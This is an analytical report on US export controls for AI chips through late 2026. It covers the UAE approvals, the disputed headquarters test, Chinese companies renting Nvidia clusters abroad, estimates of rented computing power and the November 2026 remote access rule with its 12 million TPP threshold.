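In July 2026 BIS let approved recipients in the Emirates import AI chips without individual licences. The Federal Register notice lists G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies also qualify, but state-owned companies do not. BIS set no limit on the number of chips. A Microsoft subsidiary in Abu Dhabi can receive Blackwell chips without a licence, while a French cloud company building there needs a licence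 or its own approval.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives mainly military and diplomatic reasons for easing the controls, including Emirati support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and its promise of matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep the approvals. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware quickly, but moving its senior managers out of Abu Dhabi would be much harder. The meaning of "headquartered" in the 2023 test raises a similar problem, but this one affects a company BIS wants to supply.

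The Secretary of Commerce is due to decide on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which helped review operators under the 2024 programme, have no stated role.

BIS's security standards of January 2025 covered intruders and dishonest staff but not air attack, a risk the campus has turned out to face. In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the Emirates was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. American officials would then have more sites to inspect.

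The Gulf projects were still going ahead. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in the same month that Humain was planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia and considered itself on schedule. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) described a 1-gigawatt cluster within a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus's planned capacity, were due to start operating in 2026.

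### The case for exporting more, and the objections

The Trump administration wanted other countries to build their AI industries on American technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the whole American "stack", from hardware and models to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted by Miller & Chevalier). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that the Gulf partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025).

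Lock-in occurs because switching chip suppliers is expensive. A data centre built around Nvidia's chips also uses networking equipment and software designed for them, and its customers write programs that run best on them. Moving to Huawei's chips later would mean replacing much of that equipment and software and rewriting customers' code. A country that starts with Huawei would face the same costs if it moved to Nvidia, so the first large order can influence purchases for years.

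BIS also made it riskier to use Chinese alternatives to US chips. On the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips, including specific models of Huawei's Ascend, could violate US export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in a summary of the measures that penalties could include prison.

Lennart Heim argued that China had few chips to export in 2025. If he was right, the Gulf states would have had fewer chips if they had refused American terms, so the United States could have held out for stricter ones without losing much business to Huawei. The lock-in argument, however, is about what the owners of these data centres will buy in 2030, when Chinese production may be much larger.

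According to The Star, an earlier plan would have approved about 100,000 chips a year for the Emirates. When the number rose to as many as 500,000, some American officials thought the administration had not got enough in return, particularly on matters related to China. Some also thought the security conditions were not detailed enough for a region with close ties to Beijing.

The complaint about the lack of detail is hard to dismiss, since the public terms were so general. Servers are less likely to be smuggled out of a site run by a company such as Microsoft, because the company would have to lose track of its own equipment. American ownership does less to prevent Chinese customers from using the servers remotely. That depends on how carefully the operator checks who is renting, and the governments did not publish the standard those checks would have to meet.

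Separate deals are also less predictable than a published rule. A company planning a site in Riyadh could not look up how many chips it could import. Miller & Chevalier observed that the government was increasingly using export controls as a tool of foreign policy, and that BIS was taking longer on average to process licence applications.

### Geography in the January 2026 rule on H200s

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China, but only for exports from the United States. Shipments directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first to qualify for the review.

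While they are there, an independent laboratory must confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter has declared. The laboratory has to meet a headquarters test of its own:

- It must be headquartered in the United States.
- It must not be under the control of a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or of one whose ultimate parent is.
- It must carry out the tests in the United States.

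A German laboratory would fail the first condition. An American one that a Chinese group had bought would fail the second.

If the buyer plans to rent out remote access to the chips, the applicant must also list the intended customers located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Customers elsewhere must be listed if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in one of those eight places. BIS did not say why it chose these eight rather than all of D:5. The choice makes little difference for a cloud company in Shanghai, because most of its customers are probably in China and have to be listed anyway.

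The applicant has to get the names of intended customers from the buyer, and the list may be out of date within months. BIS partly allowed for this by requiring the applicant to verify that the cloud provider will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence unless BIS authorises it.

The rule is stricter for Chinese companies' sites outside China than for those inside it. Alibaba could get individual consideration for H200s going to Hangzhou, while the same order for its data centre in Singapore would face a presumption of denial. BIS gave no reason for the difference. Its statement that it was keeping the presumption for such foreign sites became relevant to a dispute over whether Chinese companies abroad still needed licences.

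### Doubt about the headquarters test

The dispute arose because BIS had made the headquarters test for the more strictly controlled chips part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. After May 2025, only that requirement obliged a supplier to get a licence to sell B200s to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia, and BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. On a literal reading, BIS was enforcing the headquarters test for the weaker chips in 3A090.b but not for the best ones.

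On 31 May 2026, Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters reported that an unsigned paper about this gap, containing the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened", had been circulating in Washington. A chip industry source estimated that suppliers had exported hundreds of thousands of chips through the gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely bought them "at scale". According to Asia Times, the companies had routed their purchases through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

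The estimate comes from a single anonymous source, and Reuters said the true number was unclear. Even 200,000 chips would be more than five times the number ByteDance planned to use through Aolani Cloud. Nvidia told Reuters that it could not have made such sales, because the Commerce Department had separately imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. This is a good reason to doubt that Nvidia sold the chips directly, but server makers and distributors also sell machines containing Nvidia's chips, and a letter to Nvidia would not necessarily bind them.

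BIS answered the question the same day, a Sunday. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied to these chips, wherever the buyer was located outside the United States. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the test also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

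The argument for the literal reading was that Kessler had told his staff not to enforce "the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule", with no exception for any part of it. The licence requirement for a B200 going to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia was now part of that rule. The rule had replaced the 2023 wording, which could not return until BIS amended the regulations.

BIS reasoned that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements did not affect the licence requirement, because the licence requirement dated from November 2023. The 2025 press release gives this reading some support, since its criticism is of "new requirements" due to start on 15 May. The January 2026 rule also supports it, because BIS would have had no reason to keep a policy of refusing licences to Chinese companies abroad if they did not need licences. The GAO's decision helps BIS too, because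 if the AI Diffusion Rule was legally in effect throughout, so was the licence requirement.

BIS has the better argument about what the law required, but exporters can fairly complain that it did not give them clear notice. BIS could have settled the matter with one more sentence in the press release. Instead, it took a year to answer clearly, and did so only after the paper had begun to circulate. The gap would not have existed if BIS had formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and restored the 2023 text.

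The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) that confusion across the industry could have led to accidental violations. It noted that BIS had pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which might mean more enforcement was coming.

Sellers also face a greater risk of penalties for innocent mistakes than they did in 2023. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* warned that BIS could pursue sales under strict liability, without having to prove that the seller knew who was behind the buyer. For the stricter class of chips, this follows from the move to a different part of the regulations. The 2023 provision applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent, whereas the worldwide requirement had no such condition.

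BIS still did not define "ultimate parent". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that the guidance once refers to a company's "ultimate parent companies", in the plural. If a company can have more than one, a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company would probably need a licence. The State Department removed Cambodia from its list of embargoed countries in November 2025, and BIS removed it from D:5 in February 2026, so a company based there no longer met the test.

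According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026), McGuire thought the guidance left another gap. Chip factories such as TSMC in Taiwan were supposed to make extra checks on orders for AI chips, but BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing this. Miller & Chevalier wrote that the separate January 2025 rule on those checks remained in effect. Both may be right, because a factory could still have to presume that a Singaporean customer's design was a restricted AI chip. With the worldwide licence requirement unenforced, however, it would not need a licence to deliver the chip to Singapore unless the customer was really Chinese. A Chinese company could exploit this through a well-disguised front company.

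The EAR normally forbid anyone to use, store or service an item they know was involved in a violation. In the guidance, BIS also allowed "bona fide operators" of existing data centres to keep using and maintaining their chips until further notice if they otherwise followed the rules, but did not define the term. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia that had bought B200s during the gap could therefore probably keep running them, although its supplier would need a licence to send any more.

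## 2023 to 2026: Chinese companies rent computing power abroad

Reports of Chinese companies renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad became more common from 2025, and the deals grew larger. Advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left such rentals outside the Export Administration Regulations. By August 2026 BIS's enforcement staff were examining the deals, although most appeared to be lawful.

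### ByteDance, INF Tech and Tencent

The largest of these deals was ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, was supplying Aolani, and ByteDance intended to use the servers for AI research, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

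It was not entirely clear who was funding the Malaysian project, which matters because the sale would have needed a licence under the headquarters test if ByteDance had been buying the servers. Aolani said that its customers neither owned the chips nor had claims over them, The Decoder reported, and Nvidia did not object to the plan. On those facts, the arrangement was lawful in March 2026. But a tenant that rents most of a cluster can use it almost as fully as an owner could, at least until the lease ends.

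INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rented a smaller cluster in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, from Aivres to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which paid around $100 million. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports, citing the Journal, that Indosat bought the servers after securing INF Tech as a customer. Indosat therefore knew who would use them, but under the rules at the time this knowledge did not make the rental an export.

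Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the access as legal and notes that INF Tech was not on the Entity List. However, a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. That stake is below the Affiliates Rule's 50% threshold, so it would not by itself have brought Aivres under Inspur's restrictions even while the rule was in force.

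Tencent turned to Japan, one of the closest American allies, for computing power. In December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie describes such rentals as neither secret nor illegal. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The count does not show whether they obtained it, but it suggests that interest went beyond consumer internet companies.

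Alibaba and ByteDance were also renting computing power in South-East Asia to train their newest language models. The AI Diffusion Rule's published limits on renting covered only very large training runs and military or intelligence customers, so TechSpot's *Alibaba, ByteDance moving AI training offshore* overstates the rule when it says such renting would have been a violation.

Carnegie found that Chinese tenants had reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Johor's contracted data-centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures cited in Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). Chinese customers account for only part of that growth, because American cloud companies were building there too.

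### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with its main data centres in Malaysia, is the most disputed case. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). At the price of ByteDance's planned cluster, $4.6 billion would buy about 66,000 B200s, or a larger number of older chips. An earlier New York Times investigation had put the purchases at roughly $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

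Bloomberg then compared Megaspeed's imports with the equipment in its known data centres and found that they did not match. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* repeats this finding and says that Megaspeed became South-East Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in less than three years. According to Thairath, the company had little cash of its own and did not explain where the money came from. The US government began investigating who owned Megaspeed and whether it had smuggled chips into China, and the Singapore authorities opened their own inquiry.

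Whether Megaspeed broke American law depends on facts that were still in dispute:

- If it was really a Singaporean company and kept the chips in Malaysia, it could lawfully buy them and rent them to Alibaba.
- If its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers needed licences for the chips from November 2023, whoever used them.
- If it sent chips to China without a licence, that was illegal whoever owned the company.

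Megaspeed denied all the allegations, and Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties. The research group C4ADS investigated Megaspeed's ownership using corporate and trade records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) maps the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny, which appears to be Megaspeed. The US government blacklisted the Malaysian unit in November 2026, which cut off supplies but did not publicly settle who owned the company. The case is therefore weaker evidence about lawful rental than INF Tech's, but it is good evidence of how hard it is to tell rental from the other two possibilities, because in all three a supplier sees a large order from a new Singaporean company.

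### Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, did the most to make rental a political issue. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote that Moonshot had trained the model on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to get around the export controls. He did not name the operator, and the published accounts do not give the number of chips.

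Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's best model. If he was right, K3's scores were partly due to copying and are weaker evidence of what a company can do with rented chips alone.

His legal claim was doubtful too. Thailand was outside the destination control in July 2026, so a Thai operator with no Chinese parent could buy GB300s without a licence and rent them out. Caijing lists three situations in which a Chinese tenant would still have been in legal trouble: if it was on the Entity List or under American financial sanctions, if it hid its real owners from the operator, or if it had the chips shipped to China. The first is less certain than Caijing suggests for a company that was only on the Entity List, because that list restricts the supply of items and BIS regarded rental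 as a service.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began compiling two lists of countries. The first covered countries with black markets that moved chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. The second covered countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, which was unusual because remote use was not an offence.

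Moonshot's reported deals in the autumn show how much the servers' location mattered. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputed the documents. BIS did not license B300s for China, so if the servers were there, someone had almost certainly broken the law to bring them in.

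In the same period, Moonshot AI was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud providers. Hess (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not restrict such a sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly wanted capacity for inference (running finished models for users) but also asked about training clusters. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that it also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which it dropped in the week that BIS announced the remote access rule.

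Other Chinese developers had expected restrictions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described them trying to reserve capacity abroad a few days before BIS announced the rule.

### Estimates of rented computing power

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Measured by TPP, a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The four deals of known size described above, two for ByteDance and one each for Tencent and INF Tech, total about 140,000 H100 equivalents, including clusters that were only planned.

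National totals are much larger and less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chips from Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. A second ChinaTalk writer then estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads needed and got almost the same total. The agreement is only mild support, since that writer knew the first result and described the demand-based method as less precise.

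*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) covers only rental. Its lower bound is based on deals that journalists have confirmed, and its upper bound is the number of chips available to rent worldwide, which would be correct only if Chinese companies were renting them all. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers smuggling. It started with indictments and news investigations, which suggested nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and then allowed for undetected chips.

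In the most recent estimate, from an October 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the share of Chinese AI companies' computing power that came from chips rented abroad at 24%, and the share from smuggled chips at 22%. That leaves 54% for Chinese-made chips and legal imports. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) reports the estimate, citing the Wall Street Journal.

| Source | Period | Rented abroad, H100 equivalents | Smuggled | Chinese total |
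|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Not stated | About 1 million | Included in total | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Chips sold 2022 to 2025 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Not estimated | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | About three times the smuggled amount |
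| Institute for Progress, in 정 | End of 2026 | 1 million | About 1 million | 4.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, in 정 | End of 2027, on trends before the November rule | 2.8 million | Not given | 8.8 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate would put smuggled chips at about a third of Chinese computing power, compared with 22% in the Institute for Progress report. Much of the difference may be because Epoch AI's totals for China leave out chips rented abroad, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains. Without those chips, the smuggled share in the Institute's figures rises to 29%.

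*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) separately puts the amount of restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to around a million H100s, or more if many of the chips are Blackwells.

A million rented H100 equivalents is therefore a reasonable central estimate for 2026, but it could be off by several hundred thousand either way. The known deals cover only a modest part of it. Megaspeed's servers might add about as much capacity as the four deals above, and the rest depends on less well-documented contracts and assumptions about the market. The growth in rented capacity is clearer than its size. Under the Institute's forecast, it would have nearly tripled in 2027 and reached about a third of China's total.

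Rented chips probably also matter more for training than their share suggests. A developer needs thousands of chips in one place to train a large model, and operators such as Aolani offered clusters of that size. A company that buys smuggled servers in small lots may have as many chips but be unable to use them together.

### Whether renting is safer than selling

The main security argument for permitting rental, made by Heim and Egan in 2023, is that an operator can cut off a tenant. This was partly borne out in November 2026, when Moonshot lost its Indonesian deal within days of a new American rule. No rule could have cut off its access to chips already in its own building.

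For most of this period, the US government had no clear power to order foreign operators to cut off Chinese customers. Aolani and Indosat were foreign companies with multi-year contracts and a strong incentive to keep their customers. The United States could threaten to withhold future chips, which puts considerable pressure on an operator that is growing but much less on one that already has all the chips it needs.

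The timing of a cut-off also matters, because ending a lease stops the tenant's next training run but doesn't affect a finished model whose weights the tenant has already copied. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations, the January 2025 threshold for a frontier model, in about five weeks. Sending home a model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about six hours over a one-gigabit connection.

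INF Tech's cluster would have needed about a year and a half for the same training run. A rule that treated all rentals alike would therefore have covered many customers who could not train a frontier model in a useful time, which is a good argument for a size threshold.

Data-centre staff told Caijing that many Chinese companies already followed a pattern called 外训内推, "train abroad, infer at home". They trained models on Nvidia chips overseas and ran the finished models on weaker chips in China. For these companies, renting was a close substitute for owning because they rented chips for training, when they most needed the best ones.

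Moonshot's planning supports this. According to 정, the company expected that losing overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. A company facing new restrictions has some reason to exaggerate the harm, but also reason to play it down to reassure investors and customers.

Supporters of rental also argue that an operator can monitor what a tenant does. An operator can see how many chips a job uses and for how long, so it can easily tell a month-long run on 20,000 chips from a shopping website. It usually cannot see what the model is for. Before November 2026, US rules also did not generally require an operator in Malaysia to monitor tenants or report its findings to BIS.

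Observation probably deters some uses. If a Chinese weapons laboratory uploaded secret designs to a server in Japan, the operator or an allied intelligence service might read them, so renting chips is much less useful than owning them for that kind of work. But a company could train a general model abroad without using any secret data, and the laboratory could then adapt the model at home with far fewer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security later gave this general concern as its reason for acting, arguing that advanced models trained on such computing power could support military and intelligence work.

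The commercial argument for allowing rental is stronger. Nvidia earns money on a B200 whether an American company or Aolani buys it, and when ByteDance rents the chips, part of its budget goes to an American supplier. But the revenue goes to chip makers, while American AI developers face better competitors. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American chips and cloud services abroad also give Chinese models a platform on which to spread. Rental therefore worked against the administration's plan to export the whole American stack, because it supplied only the chips, and supplied them to the makers of rival models.

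Renting may also weaken demand for Chinese chips. A developer that can use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Johor has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's processors and help Huawei find their faults. In the short term the effect on Huawei's sales is probably small, because Huawei can sell every chip it makes and its main difficulty is making enough of them. It will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

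The weight of these points depends partly on how fast AI is improving. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, at the centre of the American debate over technology controls. If progress compounds like this, a year of access to large clusters now could be worth more than a year of access later, and a promise to cut tenants off in an emergency is worth less. If progress is slower, the United States loses less by waiting and keeping the revenue.

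Closing the rental route would also give Chinese companies more reason to smuggle chips, and the United States could neither count on revenue from smuggled chips nor cut off access to them. This is a real drawback, but smugglers would struggle to replace all of the lost capacity because they have to move hundreds of thousands of chips without attracting attention, whereas Aolani could openly announce itself as an Nvidia partner.

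### Attempts to control rental before November 2026

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published its first proposal on rented computing, a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have had to verify each customer's name and address, record payment methods and internet addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

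Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's purchases could let it train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Commerce could then have restricted or banned accounts held by particular people or in particular countries. Commerce relied on emergency economic powers and two executive orders, from 2021 and 2023, rather than the EAR, so it did not have to argue that a rental was an export.

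This would have filled the information gap that CSET described in 2023, but would not have covered most of the cases above. Aolani, Indosat and Megaspeed were foreign operators that ran their own servers rather than reselling an American cloud. A strict rule for American providers alone might have sent them more Chinese customers.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on the 2021 order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term, but Commerce did not later use that order against the offshore rentals described here.

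BIS tried a narrower approach on 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement it explained how existing controls on weapons and military intelligence could apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. A licence could be necessary in three situations if the party concerned knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or for military-intelligence purposes:

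- A supplier sends advanced chips to a cloud provider that will train the model for such a company.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for this purpose, which BIS said could count as an in-country transfer.
- An American person or company provides support or services that help with the training.

The second situation went further than the 2009 opinion, because BIS was now saying that a change in what the chips were used for could itself require a licence. But the statement interpreted existing rules and did not create a general ban on Chinese tenants. A provider training a shopping assistant for Alibaba did not need a licence, and one training a general-purpose model would rarely have known that an army might use it later. The statement did not prevent the Tencent and ByteDance deals, which both came after it.

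Stanciuc reports that the department also drafted restrictions on selling chips to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling, then shelved them. The department hesitated to restrict rental partly because Congress had written BIS's powers around the movement of goods, and it was unclear whether the bureau could regulate a cloud contract.

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in the House in April 2025, would settle that question by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet. BIS could then require a licence for that use even if nothing is shipped or transferred. The bill does not itself ban any rental, and it authorises no new money for enforcement.

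The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after less than 15 minutes of debate. All the votes against came from Republicans (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). The margin shows that few House members by then wanted to leave rentals of computing power outside export controls. The vote came two months before the ByteDance plan became public and six months before Kimi K3.

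The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to its Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill introduced by Senator David McCormick in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill was still in committee in August, and on 4 December 2026 Nanos and colleagues listed the Act as pending legislation. It was therefore not law when BIS issued the remote access rule. That rule applies to the supply of chips to data centres, so it rests on the bureau's existing powers over goods. The Act could still affect rentals inside the United States, where Chinese customers can use chips that were never exported. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

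## November 2026: a licence to supply computing power to companies from restricted countries

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site will give a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau remote use of more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s). The remote access rule added this requirement to the EAR in a new section, § 744.24. For large customers, the requirement closes the rental gap that the headquarters test had left open for three years.

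BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Some shipments already on their way have a further 30 days, subject to conditions, according to Morrison Foerster.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, wrote the rule, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This is unusual for a rule issued by BIS. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The authorship probably doesn't affect the rule's legal force, since BIS issued it. But BIS staff now have to interpret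 and enforce a text that other officials drafted, and exporters will ask them what its terms mean.

### The security reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Suppliers already needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia. Now they also need one if an unrelated Malaysian company buys the chips and rents enough of them to the group.

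The stated danger is that rented chips could be used to train or run advanced models that support military and intelligence work. The rule's examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation.

A limit on computing power guards against some of these dangers better than others. At the limit of 12 million TPP, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the January 2025 threshold for a frontier model, would take more than ten years. Smaller projects remain possible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but slower connections. A customer just under the limit could do that much computing in about five months.

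Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit in the memory of five servers with eight H100s each, and a customer can rent 94 such servers without exceeding the limit. A group that wanted a strong model for cyber-espionage might need only one copy. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models and to serving millions of users, but not to a small team misusing an existing model.

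### How the test works

A party needs a licence under § 744.24 for an export, reexport or in-country transfer if all of these are true:

1. The item is a covered AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology.
2. The party has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the item is for use in a data centre.
3. The data centre will provide direct or indirect access to more than 12 million TPP.
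4. The access is "to or for" a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

The section applies regardless of the operator's nationality. A Japanese operator in Osaka and an American one in Dublin both come under it if they have such a customer.

The section covers the chips in 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory. It applies to the weaker processors in 3A090.b as well as the H100 and its successors. It also covers 4A090 computers and the related products in ".z" paragraphs. It does not cover chips that fall just below the 3A090 thresholds, such as the H20, no matter how many a data centre rents out.

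The knowledge condition means suppliers have to find out about their customers' customers. A supplier that knew of an advance rental agreement like the one between INF Tech and Indosat would now need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence". They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which is a wider test than the one for a licence. If a Chinese investor owns a tenth of a Thai company, the exporter should know about the stake, but it alone would not make the Thai company a restricted customer.

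The words "direct or indirect" presumably cover resale. If a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore broker that rents them to a company in Shenzhen, the Shenzhen company has indirect access. The word "for" seems to cover a contractor in Singapore that trains a model for a Chinese company, even if that company never logs in.

The rule determines a customer's nationality using the wording of the 2023 headquarters test, so the uncertainties about ultimate parents remain. It may also cover some Western businesses. A German carmaker's subsidiary with its own head office in Shanghai is arguably "headquartered in" China. If so, a supplier would need a licence to rent a large cluster in Frankfurt to the subsidiary, but not to its parent.

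### The threshold in chips and racks

To find the total, an operator adds up the TPP of the individual chips. On Nvidia's figures, using dense speeds, the limit works out as follows:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Most that stay within 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 94 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips | 2.88 million | 4 |
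| GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 faster Blackwell chips | 4.32 million | 2 |

The 758th H100 brings the total processing performance to 12,000,656. The 333 B200s would cost about $23 million at the per-chip price of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

The GB300 rack counts for 50% more than the GB200 rack because Nvidia raised its speed at 4-bit precision. Its 8-bit speed is the same, but TPP uses the precision that gives the highest result. The extra 4-bit speed helps mostly with running finished models, so a company that rents GB300s for training uses up its allowance faster without gaining much.

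A single Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newer rack, is close to the limit. Nvidia advertises about 2.5 million trillion 4-bit operations per second for training, which gives a TPP of about 10 million. For inference it advertises 3.6 million trillion, which would give a TPP of 14.4 million, but that speed depends on compressing data inside the chip. If BIS counted the inference speed as dense arithmetic, a supplier would need a licence to rent even one rack to a Chinese company.

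The limit is a fixed number, so it allows fewer machines with each new generation of chips. The 1,000 A100s that the Hangzhou company in the earlier example wanted in 2022 have a total TPP of about 5 million, so a foreign operator could still rent them to the company without a licence under § 744.24.

The large deals reported before November were far above the limit. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would come to about 108 times the limit and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan to 45 times. The limit also covers medium-sized clusters such as INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta, which would come to nearly eight times the limit.

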